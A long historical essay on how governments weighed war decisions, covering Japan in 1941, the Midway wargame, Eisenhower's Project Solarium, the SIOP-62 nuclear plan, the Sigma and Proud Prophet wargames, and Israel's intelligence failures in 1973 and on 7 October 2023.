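Prospect theory fits the language of the time well, and better than the idea that nobody had told the leaders the facts. But unlike Kahneman and Tversky's subjects, Japan's leaders did not know the odds. Wada finds that they were optimistic about Germany's war and their own opening campaign, so their small chance of winning may not have looked small to them. If so, prospect theory is not needed to explain why they fought. Their plan for ending the war, adopted on 15 November, relied on helping Germany and Italy to defeat Britain, and nobody had arranged this with either ally.

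The other difficulty is explaining how Japan came to have only bad options. It could have accepted American terms, which meant withdrawing its troops from China. *The Evaluation of Decision to Wage War Against the United States* (Kobayashi, 2025) also uses prospect theory, but looks at the army's desires and emotions in the theory's first stage, when people frame a choice before they weigh it. According to records in the Japanese archive JACAR, the Foreign Minister said at a meeting on 12 October that there was still room for agreement on the troops. Tojo would not give way. The Prime Minister, Fumimaro Konoe, resigned within days, and Tojo succeeded him.

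Some of the silence around these meetings was the kind Janis described. According to Friar Musings' *October 1941* (2026), most of the military leaders in the cabinet showed in private that month that they doubted success, but did not say so in council. Eri Hotta's *Japan 1941*, which Kingston reviews in *A High-Stakes Gamble*, argues that very few leaders wanted the war and nobody was willing to stop it. Richard Smethurst's essay *Planning for War* (2020) asks why army staff officers, who were trained to compare national strengths and did so, disregarded the result.

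Japan's leaders heard the main forecast, that Japan would probably lose a long war. Nagano gave it to the Emperor, and Suzuki put it in writing. Both also used it to argue for a quick decision, because Japan was using up its oil every month it waited. Germany's generals had reasoned in much the same way about Russia's growing army before 1914. Japan's leaders chose war despite the forecast because they thought the alternative was worse. More research of the same kind would hardly have changed their minds. A credible account of what Japan could keep if it left China might have done more.

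### The fleet's games and Midway

The Institute's students had studied whether to fight, a question their superiors had not asked them to settle. Games about how to fight were more likely to influence decisions, provided officers played them while the plan was still a draft.

From 10 to 13 September 1941, the commanders and staffs of the Combined Fleet, Japan's main naval force, met at the Naval Staff College in Tokyo to wargame the conquest of South-East Asia, with their commander, Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, as chief referee. A specially chosen group secretly examined the surprise attack on Hawaii. The Naval General Staff already had a nearly finished draft operations plan. According to a Japanese monograph, it based the final version on the plans from these games and settled it informally on 20 October. But the Naval General Staff resisted the Hawaii attack for weeks after the games, and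 gave in when Yamamoto let it be known that he would otherwise resign.

The Midway game came later in the planning. The navy had adopted the operation on 5 April 1942 as a compromise between Yamamoto and the Naval General Staff, and the Emperor had approved it by 16 April. Yamamoto held the game aboard his flagship, the battleship *Yamato*, from 1 to 4 May, about a month before the battle. Few of the players had had time to study the plan.

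The Naval War College Museum's *You Sank My Aircraft Carrier!* recounts the well-known story of Japan's wargame for Midway, then disputes much of it. In that story, the player commanding the Americans sent land-based bombers from Midway against the Japanese carriers. An umpire rolled dice and scored nine hits, enough to sink two carriers, *Akagi* and *Kaga*. Rear Admiral Matome Ugaki, Yamamoto's chief of staff and the chief umpire, cut the hits to three, so *Akagi* stayed afloat. *Kaga* sank, but returned in a later game about the next operation, against New Caledonia and Fiji. In the real battle, American aircraft destroyed both ships and the other two carriers in the force. People often tell the story alongside Millennium Challenge 2002, an American exercise whose controllers also refloated sunken ships.

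No record of the game survives, and the only witness to the overruling is Mitsuo Fuchida, who commanded *Akagi*'s air group and published his account in 1951. His testimony on other events is unreliable. He wrote that the Japanese carriers were minutes from launching their own strike when the American dive bombers arrived, but according to official records the aircraft were still in their hangars. He also falsely claimed to have attended the Japanese surrender aboard the USS *Missouri*. His book criticised the wartime high command, and Ugaki could not respond because he had died in 1945.

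Even if Fuchida told the truth, Ugaki had a good reason to reduce the number of hits. In June, B-17 bombers from Midway dropped dozens of bombs on the carriers from high altitude, and every one missed. Both the original nine hits and the three that Ugaki allowed were far too many. Dive bombers from American carriers did the damage. Refloating *Kaga* was also defensible if the staff only wanted to rehearse the next operation at full strength, but it was a mistake if they wanted to know whether the fleet could sustain both operations, one after the other.

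Even if the ruling on the bombers was fair, it left open what the carriers would do if American aircraft caught them while their own were attacking Midway. The officers seem to have noticed this problem. After the game, Yamamoto reportedly told the carrier commander, Chuichi Nagumo, to keep half his strike aircraft armed against ships, though nobody put this in the written orders. Nagumo held those aircraft back on the morning of 4 June. But when his first wave reported that Midway needed another attack, and no scout had yet reported an American fleet, he ordered the reserve to replace its torpedoes with bombs.

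## American nuclear planning and crisis games, 1953–1983

When Dwight Eisenhower became president in January 1953, he inherited a Cold War strategy that depended on a large and growing military. Defence had taken 68 per cent of federal spending in 1952. Eisenhower doubted that the country could sustain this indefinitely, and he wanted his officials to work out other strategies in full before he chose one. But by the end of his second term, his administration had approved a nuclear war plan that left a president almost no choice.

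### Three teams argue before the president

On 8 May 1953 Eisenhower discussed the problem with his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, in the White House solarium, which gave Project Solarium its name. According to *Project Solarium* (Smith, Clayton and Bray, 2025), the two men outlined three strategies and had a panel of experts draft precise instructions for each. Three task forces of seven people each then made the strongest case they could for their assigned strategy.

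Task Force A argued for containment, which meant stopping Soviet expansion and waiting for Soviet power to decline. Its leader, the diplomat George Kennan, had devised that policy under the previous president. Task Force B, under Major General James McCormack, proposed drawing a line around the Soviet bloc and threatening general war if Communist forces crossed it. Task Force C, under Vice Admiral Richard Conolly, argued for "rollback", an effort to break Soviet control of Eastern Europe and China. The teams received identical documents and briefings, then worked separately for six weeks at the National War College in Washington.

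The instructions required each team to estimate forces, costs, casualties, timetables and allies' reactions, so no team could simply praise a general idea. *Memorandum to the National Security Council by the Executive Secretary* (Lay, 1953) summarised the results. Task Force A put the long-run cost of its policy at about 40 billion dollars a year and argued that the economy could sustain this for a decade or more. Task Force B held that small wars on the edges of the Soviet bloc drained the United States. Task Force C thought the Soviet Union would never collapse on its own, and Kennan's team asked what anyone would put in place of the Soviet government after winning a war against it.

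The teams briefed Eisenhower on 16 July. According to the minutes of the National Security Council (1953), he called their briefings the best staff work he had ever heard and remarked that the only thing worse than losing a global war was winning one. He then asked the teams to combine their best features into one policy. They refused because they disagreed about what the Soviet leaders wanted and thought a compromise would be "watered-down". Eisenhower seemed "very put out", and the council's staff had to merge the cases.

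The exercise led to NSC 162/2, the October 1953 directive at the core of Eisenhower's "New Look" strategy. The directive kept containment, did not try to free countries already under Communist control, and relied on nuclear weapons because they cost less than large armies. The exercise also showed divided officials why the president had rejected the alternatives. Andrew Goodpaster, who had served on Task Force C, said that afterwards Eisenhower no longer had to try to influence every decision.

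*Solarium at 70* (Hudson, 2023) traces Solarium's high reputation through seventy years of writing about it. Several historians Hudson discusses think that Eisenhower already knew roughly what he wanted and used the exercise to win over his officials. Others point out that he asked no team to argue for a negotiated relaxation of tension, that the intelligence was thin, and that defence costs kept rising. The government kept the documents secret until 1985, and as far as anyone knows no later president has repeated the exercise. Smith and colleagues suggest that it may have helped to prevent nuclear war, though a single exercise cannot establish this. Solarium does show that a president can hear serious cases for incompatible strategies if he orders people to prepare them and protects them while they do.

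Eisenhower did not apply the same method to the nuclear plans that the New Look required. The American stockpile grew from about 1,000 weapons in 1953 to more than 18,000 by 1961, according to the National Park Service.

### How SIOP-62 assigned its weapons

By the late 1950s several American commanders had their own plans for nuclear war. Bombers of the Strategic Air Command (SAC), the air force's long-range nuclear force, covered about half the targets, and forces in Europe, the Atlantic and the Pacific covered the rest. Some commanders had chosen the same targets, and their aircraft could have flown into one another's explosions. In August 1960 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, ordered one plan for all of them. General Thomas Power, the head of SAC, directed a joint staff in Omaha that produced the Single Integrated Operational Plan for fiscal year 1962 (SIOP-62),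 which took effect in April 1961.

*The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan* (1961), a Joint Chiefs of Staff briefing for President Kennedy, describes how the planners chose targets. The Omaha staff began with more than 80,000 possible targets and reduced them to 3,729 installations. Many were close enough together that one explosion could destroy several, so the staff chose 1,060 aim points, which it called "desired ground zeros". A later internal history gives the number of aim points as 1,043.

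The staff then decided how many weapons to send to each point. Eisenhower had approved a minimum 75 per cent chance of getting a weapon to each target, but the planners wanted 95 per cent for targets that directly threatened the United States, which took many more weapons. If each weapon has an even chance of getting through, two weapons give a 75 per cent chance that at least one arrives, but a 95 per cent chance takes five. With five, at least two would reach the target in about four cases out of five, and critics called the result "overkill".

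Finally, the planners put the whole attack on a schedule. Missiles would strike first, then aircraft based near the Soviet Union, then bombers from the United States. The first weapons would destroy air defences to open corridors for the crews behind them. A "strike timing sheet" gave each crew an arrival time so that it would not be killed by another crew's weapon. Each wave depended on the one before, much as each troop train did in the German railway plan of 1914.

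The plan's fourteen options differed only in how long the forces had to prepare, and so in how many could take off. With fifteen minutes' warning, the United States could launch the alert force, which carried 1,685 weapons. With fourteen hours or more, it could launch 3,267 weapons. Every option targeted the same mixture of nuclear bases, other military targets, government centres and cities.

*U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (Unredacted, 2011) reports the Joint Chiefs' June 1961 estimates of how many people the US nuclear war plan would kill: about 108 million in the Soviet Union, 104 million in China and 2.6 million in Poland. The Soviet figure is given as 54 per cent of a population of 217 million, which would actually be 117 million. The alert force alone would have killed about 80 million Soviet citizens. The Joint Chiefs nevertheless expected a surprise American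 attack to severely damage only 42 per cent of the Soviet forces that could strike back.

The plan called for attacking China even if China had taken no part in the war. The 1960 policy required the planners to aim to destroy the war-making power of the "Sino-Soviet Bloc", so they treated the two governments as one enemy, although the two were already quarrelling. The planners let a president withhold strikes on most targets in Eastern Europe, because the Joint Chiefs did not want to alienate people who might prove friendly, but they made no similar provision for China. Because the planners had assumed both countries would be fighting, Chinese people would have died over a Soviet attack on Berlin without anyone having to decide that they should.

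### Kennedy's briefing

In the summer of 1961 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, threatened the Western position in Berlin. Carl Kaysen, a member of Kennedy's staff, studied whether SIOP-62 would be useful if fighting began there. In his White House memorandum of 5 September, *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961), he wrote that the concepts behind the plan might be "inappropriate to the current situation". *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration* (Burr, 2001) explains that Kaysen proposed preparing a much smaller surprise strike on the handful of Soviet long-range missiles. He hoped that the Soviet Union would then spare American cities.

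The Joint Chiefs briefed Kennedy on 13 September and told him the plan was "designed for execution as a whole". He could order the forces to leave out some kinds of target, such as cities, but they warned of "grave risks". The staff could not rework the plan quickly once the order had gone out, and bombers that stayed behind might not survive on the ground. They added that Soviet commanders would probably be unable to tell a strike on military targets from a total attack. About 800 of the aim points were military, many of them near cities, and fallout would kill millions even if the forces struck only military targets.

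Six days later, Kennedy's military adviser, General Maxwell Taylor, sent the Joint Chiefs a list of the president's questions. *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to Gen. Lemnitzer, September 19* lists the plan's alleged weaknesses, including that leaving out planned targets might cause "dangerous confusion". Kennedy asked whether the forces could spare China, Eastern Europe or the cities, and what would happen after a false alarm. He met General Power the next day. Power doubted the new intelligence that the Soviet Union had very few long-range missiles, and recommended striking first if nuclear war became inevitable.

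The chairman of the Joint Chiefs, General Lyman Lemnitzer, replied in October that SIOP-62 was "far better than anything previously in existence". He promised more flexibility in the next version but did not take up Kaysen's idea. In 1953 Lemnitzer had sat on Solarium's Task Force C, which had to make the best case for one of three strategies. Nobody in 1961 had organised a team to develop an alternative to the Omaha plan, so the president could compare it only with Kaysen's paper. Khrushchev dropped his Berlin deadline in October.

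### Two decades to obtain limited options

Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara had also found the plan appalling. Its successor, SIOP-63, took effect on 1 August 1962 and had five main attack options, which allowed a president to try to spare cities or to withhold strikes on whole countries. Thousands of combinations were possible in theory. But *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* (Burr, 2007) shows that the plan still required very high levels of destruction and assigned about 80 weapons to the Moscow area alone. In November 1962, the Joint Chiefs advised that any significant departure from the plan was "neither necessary nor desirable", according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*.

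Richard Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger were briefed on the nuclear war plan, the SIOP, in January 1969, a week after Nixon took office. They thought no enemy would believe a threat to launch the large attacks it called for, and no president could use them in a crisis over Europe or the Middle East. Two years later the plan's smallest option still required some 3,200 bombs and warheads. *The Nixon Administration, the SIOP, and the Search for Limited Nuclear Options* (Burr, 2005) recounts that Kissinger began asking the Pentagon for smaller options but got little for several years. The Joint Chiefs answered that changing the plan would weaken it, and Kissinger wrote "What does this mean?" on the covering memorandum.

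Nixon signed a directive for a wide range of limited options in early 1974. Presidents did not have such options until the late 1970s or early 1980s, almost twenty years after Kennedy's questions.

Institutional resistance explains part of the delay. The only people who could write a workable plan were in Omaha, and most of them thought the existing one was right. Admiral Roy Johnson, Power's deputy there, later said that SAC wanted "to kill, overkill, overkill" because this justified more forces and a bigger budget. He was a navy officer criticising a rival service, but the army and White House scientists made similar complaints. The vulnerability of American command centres was another obstacle. A Pentagon study in Nixon's first year found that they could carry out a prepared attack but would probably not survive long enough to direct a limited nuclear war.

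Historians know all this only from partial records, because the government has never released a complete SIOP. Officials have declassified, reclassified and re-released some papers, and they still withhold target numbers from the 1960s. They have published the text of Kennedy's briefing without its charts.

### The Sigma games and the bombing of North Vietnam

While the planners in Omaha worked on general war, the Joint Chiefs' gaming staff studied a smaller war in South-East Asia. It ran about ten Sigma games on American policy there between 1962 and 1967. The games used teams of officials instead of maps and model forces. Each team wrote down what its government would do, and a control group of experts decided what happened next.

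The Joint War Games Agency's *Sigma I-64 Final Report* describes a game played from 6 to 9 April 1964 by three teams of about fifteen people. Blue played the United States and South Vietnam, Red played North Vietnam and the Viet Cong guerrillas, and Yellow played China. The agency ran a second game, Sigma II-64, in September. The players that year included McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser; General Curtis LeMay, the head of the air force; John McCone, the director of the CIA; and General Earle Wheeler, who became chairman of the Joint Chiefs that summer. John McNaughton, McNamara's chief assistant on Vietnam, played for Red.

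Blue bombed North Vietnam, gradually and then more heavily, to make it stop supporting the guerrillas. In one game, the umpires reported that, as of mid-April 1965, the air strikes had not halted the enemy's offensive and guerrilla attacks had increased. Blue then had to choose between stopping, continuing and hitting harder. *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* (Schneider and Ganz, 2024) describes the same result across the series: bombing failed, ground troops followed, and the war dragged on while support at home weakened. In 1962, a Red player had explained that his side meant to win even if it took years, while Blue seemed to want only to avoid losing.

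The United States began sustained bombing of North Vietnam on 2 March 1965 and landed Marines at Da Nang on 8 March. According to the panel in the Hoover Institution's *To War or Not to War* (2024), the bombing in the games also began that spring, the Marines landed at Da Nang on 26 February, and the American force eventually passed 500,000 men. The similar dates are weaker evidence of foresight than they seem, because officials were already discussing these steps when the umpires wrote the scenarios, much as the mock cabinet's programme in Tokyo had anticipated Japan's real moves. The bombing's failure in the games is better evidence, because many of the players expected it to work.

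The games were still evidence from expert judgement, so free umpires who doubted air power would produce a game in which air power failed. LeMay complained that the games gave air power too little weight, McNamara also dismissed them, and Bundy found the results too pessimistic. In the strongest quoted verdict, the game director said in 1964 that North Vietnam could absorb whatever *South* Vietnam could inflict, which did not settle what American bombers could do.

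The games did persuade some players. McCone and George Ball, the under secretary of state, lost confidence in bombing. Ball asked his superior, Dean Rusk, why the government was considering air attacks when a recent game had shown that they were ineffective. But Schneider and Ganz have found no evidence that the results got past McNamara to President Lyndon Johnson.

Johnson probably would not have changed course if they had. On the Hoover panel, the historian and retired general H. R. McMaster argued that Johnson wanted to avoid both a full war and a withdrawal, first to win the November 1964 election and then to pass his domestic programme. Gradual bombing gave him a middle course. McNaughton thought that even a defeat would be tolerable if the United States had visibly done its best, like a good doctor with a dying patient. An official who reasoned this way could accept a forecast that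 bombing would fail and still support it.

The officers who disliked gradual bombing drew the opposite conclusion to Ball's. The historian Mark Moyar told the panel that the Joint Chiefs wanted to strike hard at once, and that civilians got the idea of sending "signals" with small doses of force from theorists, above all the economist Thomas Schelling. So the games' main finding, that gradual bombing would fail, could support either getting out or bombing much more heavily.

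### Proud Prophet

In June 1983 the Pentagon ran Proud Prophet, a game Schelling helped to design, in which players used nuclear weapons to send signals. By then American presidents had the limited nuclear options that Nixon had asked for, and officials in the Reagan administration were discussing how they might use them. The fullest public account of the game is in *The Second Nuclear Age* (2012) by Paul Bracken, a Yale political scientist who took part.

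According to Bracken, Proud Prophet lasted about two weeks and involved hundreds of officers in Washington and at American commands abroad. Most earlier games had used invented plans and junior stand-ins for the country's leaders. Proud Prophet used the real war plans, and Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger and General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, made decisions in it themselves, although they kept their part secret at the time.

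The players tested several strategies then under discussion. In Bracken's account, war broke out in Europe, the Western allies began to lose, and the American side fired a limited number of nuclear weapons to show resolve and persuade Moscow to accept a ceasefire. The Soviet team took the strikes as an attack on its country and launched a massive salvo against the United States, and the Americans responded with a similar attack. Bracken writes that half a billion people died in the first exchanges, and that at least as many more would have died later of radiation and hunger.

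Bracken claims that the shock of the game changed American strategy. He writes that officials then quietly dropped ideas such as early nuclear use, launching missiles on warning of an attack, and trading limited strikes with the Soviet Union, and toned down their public language about nuclear war. Senior officials had learned by playing that their plans did not work, which is a better way to learn than reading a report. The timing also fits his claim, since Reagan was speaking more softly about the Soviet Union by January 1984.

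Historians cannot yet trace a change in American plans to the 1983 war game Proud Prophet, because the Pentagon blacked out much of its own report on the game before releasing it. Any change in Reagan's policy may also have had other causes. He already disliked nuclear weapons, and officials in Washington later learned how seriously Moscow had taken a NATO exercise that alarmed Soviet intelligence in November 1983. NATO kept the option of using nuclear weapons first. Americans played the Soviet team, so its furious reply in this one game shows only how American experts thought Moscow would behave.

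### Why a rigid plan might be worth having

The Joint Chiefs defended SIOP-62 as a plan that forces could carry out in the worst conditions. After a surprise attack, a president might have minutes to decide, headquarters might be gone, and surviving crews might be unable to receive new orders. In 1961 the Joint Chiefs told Kennedy that these conditions imposed an "overriding requirement for simplicity". The Pentagon later found that its command centres were weak, which suggests the Joint Chiefs were right about the need for simplicity after a surprise attack.

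The planners' argument does not justify the rest of the plan. The Berlin crisis lasted months, long enough to prepare a smaller strike. Sparing China would not have required messages to crews in flight, because the staff could have written a version without the Chinese targets beforehand. The next SIOP did let a president withhold attacks on whole countries. The planners could also handle complexity when it helped them launch more weapons, since they had managed fourteen options for different preparation times.

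A rigid plan may also make a threat more convincing. If a government has left itself only one response, an enemy cannot expect a milder one to a small attack. Task Force B relied on this reasoning in 1953, and Schelling later explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) how a side can gain by giving up its freedom to back down. Similar reasoning lies behind calls for AI developers to make binding promises.

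Suppose that seizing West Berlin is worth 10 to the Soviet Union and that the full American plan would cost it 1,000. The threat then deters if Moscow thinks the chance that the United States would carry it out is above 1 per cent. A limited strike that costs 50 deters only if the chance is above 20 per cent. Defenders of the single plan could say that nobody would take even a 1 per cent risk of the full attack. Nixon and Kissinger thought that the chance of a president killing 100 million people over Berlin, and losing American cities in return, was practically zero. Nobody could measure that chance. Proud Prophet complicates both positions. If limited strikes usually escalate, they too would cost the Soviet Union about 1,000, but a president who expects them to stay limited is more likely to order one.

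Commitment of this kind works only if the other side knows about it. Khrushchev knew that the United States had a huge arsenal, but SIOP-62 was among its most closely guarded secrets, so he could not know that American planners had prepared almost no smaller attack. The plan's rigidity therefore limited Kennedy's options without making the threat much stronger.

It may also have made war more likely by giving each side a reason to strike first. The Joint Chiefs told Kennedy that the damage to the United States would depend above all on whether it struck first. Soviet generals interviewed after the Cold War said they had constantly feared an American first strike in a crisis. According to Burr, they had believed for years that they needed an option to strike first themselves.

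## Israel in 1973 and 2023, and whether organised dissent works

Nobody in 1961 had the job of writing a rival to the Omaha plan. Israel created several jobs of this kind after Egypt and Syria took it by surprise in October 1973. It built up competing teams of analysts, and its army opened an office whose staff argue against the army's assessments. These arrangements still existed on 7 October 2023, when Hamas, the Palestinian group that ruled the Gaza Strip, surprised Israel again.

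### The Concept

Israel took the Sinai Peninsula from Egypt and the Golan Heights from Syria in 1967. About four-fifths of its soldiers were reservists, who needed time to reach their units, so a small standing army had to hold both fronts at first. Brookings' *Enigma* recounts that the army counted on at least two days' warning. In 1972 military intelligence had promised in writing that five or six days' warning was much more likely. The Agranat Commission (1974), which the government appointed to investigate the failure, found that the army had built its defence plans on this promise. Nobody had worked out in detail how the regular troops would hold both fronts alone.

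The promise seemed safe because of a theory that Israelis came to call "the Concept". According to this theory, Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep into Israel and disable its main airfields, and Syria would launch an all-out attack only alongside Egypt. Analysts could therefore judge the danger on both fronts by asking whether Egypt had the aircraft.

The theory came from good evidence. Ashraf Marwan, a son-in-law of the Egyptian president Gamal Abdel Nasser, had offered to spy for the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, around 1969. He supplied military documents and later reported that Nasser's successor, Anwar Sadat, would not go to war without long-range bombers and Scud missiles from the Soviet Union. But Sadat then settled on a smaller war, in which his army would cross the Suez Canal and stay under the cover of its anti-aircraft missiles.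 Marwan reported this change some time after April 1973. In August the Soviet Union delivered the Scuds, but Israeli military intelligence did not change its assessment.

Israel's leaders also believed more broadly that the Arab states would not start a war they were bound to lose. According to INSS, an Israeli research institute, the head of military intelligence, General Eli Zeira, told the cabinet on 24 April 1973 that Egypt knew it was weaker and was very unlikely to open fire in May. He did not allow for an enemy who would risk a limited defeat to force negotiations over Sinai.

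### How analysts explained the warnings away

Marwan had warned in April that war would begin in mid-May. Military intelligence called this very unlikely. The army called up some reservists anyway, and no war came. Egypt's exercise ended that month, but much of its artillery and bridging equipment stayed near the canal.

On 25 September King Hussein of Jordan flew secretly to a guesthouse near Tel Aviv. He told Prime Minister Golda Meir that the Syrian army was in position to attack and that he thought Egypt would cooperate. Lieutenant Colonel Zussia Keniezer, who ran military intelligence's Jordan desk, was listening from another room and concluded that war was near. Arye Shalev, his superior and the head of research, called him an alarmist.

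Shalev briefed Meir on 3 October. Syria had moved 850 tanks forward, compared with 250 in May, and 31 batteries of anti-aircraft missiles, compared with two. Shalev said the Syrians feared an Israeli attack after losing 13 aircraft in an air battle in September, and that the Egyptians were holding an exercise. He reminded Meir that his department had been right in May. She shook his hand and thanked him for calming her.

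On 5 October Soviet aircraft began to evacuate the families of Soviet advisers from Egypt and Syria. By then five of the six senior analysts who covered the two countries thought war certain or highly likely. Their department's assessment still put the probability at "low", and the ministers and generals who read it did not know that most of these analysts disagreed. Zeira had also chosen not to switch on some of Israel's most sensitive listening equipment, which might have settled the question.

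Each innocent explanation was plausible, but the department's conclusion depended on all of them being right. If four independent explanations each have a 70 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is 24 per cent.

Marwan gave a last warning during the night, and before dawn on 6 October Israel's leaders heard that the attack would come at six that evening. It came at two in the afternoon, before the reservists could reach the fronts. Israel drove the attackers back, but 2,656 of its soldiers died.

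Historians disagree about how far an intelligence failure explains Israel's unpreparedness in October 1973. Kipnis (2023) argues that the war did not surprise Israel's political leaders, who had long before forbidden the army to strike first or to mobilise as the enemy's deployment required. He is right that the Agranat Commission said little about politics, because it declined to judge the ministers' responsibility to parliament. But Meir ordered a full mobilisation on the morning the war began, despite strong political reasons against it, which suggests that she had not believed war was coming until then.

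Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel's Surprise in the 1973 War* defends the Concept as the kind of working assumption every analyst needs. Janis's term "groupthink" fits the case badly, because Keniezer and others disagreed openly within their department and their superiors overruled them.

### The Agranat reforms

The Agranat Commission recommended dismissing Zeira, Shalev and the army's chief of staff, David Elazar. It found that the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, had acted reasonably on the advice he received. It also criticised the system behind that advice, in which only military intelligence analysed information, so the chief of staff, the defence minister and the cabinet all read the same assessment.

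The government therefore set up research departments in the Mossad, the Foreign Ministry and the Shin Bet (the domestic security service), and the army's regional commands began to write their own assessments. Military intelligence opened its devil's advocate office. The commission also wanted the prime minister to have an intelligence adviser above the agencies. According to Kuperwasser's *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (2007), that post never lasted because the agencies threatened to isolate any adviser and prime ministers did not want a go-between.

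Kuperwasser, who headed military intelligence's research division until 2006, was describing his own organisation. He writes that the devil's advocate office recruited experienced officers whom other analysts respected, and that its memos went straight to the head of military intelligence and all the major decision-makers. The office also wrote papers about disasters that nobody expected. Any other analyst could write a "different opinion" memo without criticism from senior officers, though few did. Kuperwasser suggests this was because the official assessments already included their views. Analysts may also have doubted that writing a memo was safe.

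The rival analysis departments failed an early test in 1982, when Israel invaded Lebanon in alliance with a Christian militia, the Phalangists. The Mossad managed the alliance and became the militia's advocate. The head of military intelligence avoided a clash with the Mossad and the defence minister, Ariel Sharon, and did not warn that the Phalangists might kill civilians. That September the militia massacred Palestinians in the Sabra and Shatila refugee camps.

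### The captured plan of 2022

By 2023 Israel's leaders had a similar theory about Hamas. They believed it could not launch a large ground attack and would not risk the money that Gazans earned by working in Israel, according to Hanauer and Connell's *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (2024), a study for an American defence research institute. Officers again explained away evidence that did not fit the theory.

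Israeli military intelligence obtained Hamas's plan of attack in 2022 and code-named it "Jericho Wall". Bergman and Goldman report in *Israel knew Hamas' attack plan more than a year ago*, a New York Times investigation, that the plan ran to about forty pages. It called for a barrage of rockets, drones to knock out the cameras and automated guns on the border, and gunmen crossing on foot, on motorcycles and by paraglider. Israeli experts judged the plan to be beyond Hamas's abilities. Hamas used all of these methods in its attack on 7 October 2023, which killed about 1,200 people.

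The Week's *Israel reportedly had actual Hamas attack plan a year before Oct. 7* reports that on 6 July 2023 a veteran analyst in Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence agency, warned that Hamas had been training for an attack like the one in the plan. The Jerusalem Post adds that the fighters had used the same Quran quotation that appeared at the top of the plan. A colonel in the Gaza division called the scenario "totally imaginative" and advised waiting patiently. Some of the analyst's colleagues supported her, and one reminded the others that a scenario on the southern front had also seemed imaginary fifty years earlier.

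Hanauer and Connell describe other warnings from junior staff. Sentries who watched the border by camera, most of them young women, reported men with maps examining the fence, at first once or twice a week and eventually almost constantly. A senior commander threatened one sentry with a court-martial if she kept talking "nonsense". Shortly before the attack, a sergeant in Unit 8200, known as V, wrote to senior intelligence officers that Hamas forces had already practised the plan. Yet nobody had ordered analysts to look for signs that Hamas was putting Jericho Wall into effect.

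It is unclear how far up the chain of command the plan went. Bergman and Goldman write that it circulated widely among military and intelligence leaders. But according to Ynet, the chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, first heard of it two weeks after the war began, although he had earlier headed military intelligence and the command responsible for Gaza.

### What the devil's advocate wrote

The head of the devil's advocate unit also warned of an attack, according to The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, which cites Israel's Channel 12. He sent papers to senior army and government decision-makers on 21 and 26 September, and made the same argument at two intelligence meetings on 26 and 27 September. He said Hamas would soon start a confrontation because Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations and the rival Palestinian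 Authority was recovering.

If this account is right, the unit did what its founders had intended. It questioned the main assumption about Hamas in the last weeks before the attack, and it had direct access to the people in charge. But the account comes from a letter the officer wrote in December 2023, when people in military intelligence had reason to remember having doubts. His reported argument was about Hamas's motives and included no date, place or method of attack. The people who had studied the method were several ranks down, in Unit 8200 and on the border.

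### The inquiries since 2025

The army released a summary of its investigation in February 2025. PBS's *Israel's army admits failures on Oct. 7 and says it underestimated Hamas* quotes a military official who called October 7 "a complete failure". JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct. 7 failures* reports that the army counted about 5,500 attackers and 114 breaches in the fence. Military intelligence had expected a few dozen fighters at most, according to Hanauer and Connell.

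The Center for Israel Education (2025) compares the army's findings with those of the Agranat Commission. Both the army and the commission blamed misjudgement of the enemy, missed warnings and poor readiness. The army also found that it had lacked critical internal review of its estimates, which is surprising because it had kept an office for that purpose for decades.

The Shin Bet published its findings in March 2025. Michigan Public (2025) reports that 45 Israeli SIM cards came into use in Gaza between the evening of 5 October and two hours before the attack. Agents discounted them because a similar number had come into use at the same time a year earlier and nothing had followed. However, Ynet reports that Hamas had first planned to invade during the Jewish holidays in autumn 2022 but postponed it. If so, the 2022 activations may have been an early sign of the real attack. Israel Hayom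 (2026) reports that military intelligence attributed the unusual activity that night to an exercise or to Hamas's fear of an Israeli strike. Shalev had given Meir the same two explanations in 1973.

The army later dismissed several officers from the reserves, including the former heads of intelligence, operations and the southern command, according to DW. The army could not investigate the government that had set its priorities. In 1973 the cabinet ordered an inquiry about six weeks after the attack, and the commission delivered its first report the following April.

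Nearly three years after the Hamas attack, Israel still had no official commission of inquiry into it. Under existing law, the president of the Supreme Court would choose the commission's members. The government wanted a new law instead. The Jerusalem Post's *Gov't to High Court* describes a version in which parliament would first try to appoint six members with the support of 80 of its 120 deputies. In July 2026 the government told the High Court that parliament had run out of time to pass the law (Bandel 2026, *Government tells High Court it 'didn't have time' to pass October 7 inquiry law*). It also asked the judges not to rule while the inquiry was a central issue in the election campaign. In September the court put off its decision until after the election and told the government to update its position by 15 January, according to Moshe Cohen (2026) on the news site Kikar HaShabbat.

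### Can better organisation prevent surprise?

The American political scientist Richard Betts thought reforms like those the Agranat Commission recommended would disappoint. In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) he argued that intelligence failures are inevitable, because the evidence is ambiguous and every remedy has drawbacks. Analysts who always assume the worst wear out their audience and push the government into expensive or provocative steps. A leader who hears several competing assessments can choose the one he likes. An official devil's advocate may become a ritual that lets people feel they have heard the other side. Betts also thought the worst mistakes usually came from the people who received intelligence, not those who produced it. He ended by recommending "tolerance for disaster", which meant planning to survive a surprise as well as trying to prevent one.

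His central point is about false alarms. Suppose a staff reviews the evidence every week and warns the government whenever the signs of war pass some threshold. Such signs also appear in quiet weeks, so a lower threshold catches more attacks but sets off more false alarms. The table assumes that the strength of the signs follows a bell curve and averages 2.3 standard deviations higher in a week before an attack than in a quiet week. For the better analysts, it assumes a gap of 3 standard deviations.

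| | Attacks that the staff catches | False alarms in 1,000 quiet weeks |
|---|---|---|
| High threshold | 50 per cent | 10 |
| Low threshold | 90 per cent | About 150 |
| Low threshold, better analysts | 90 per cent | About 40 |

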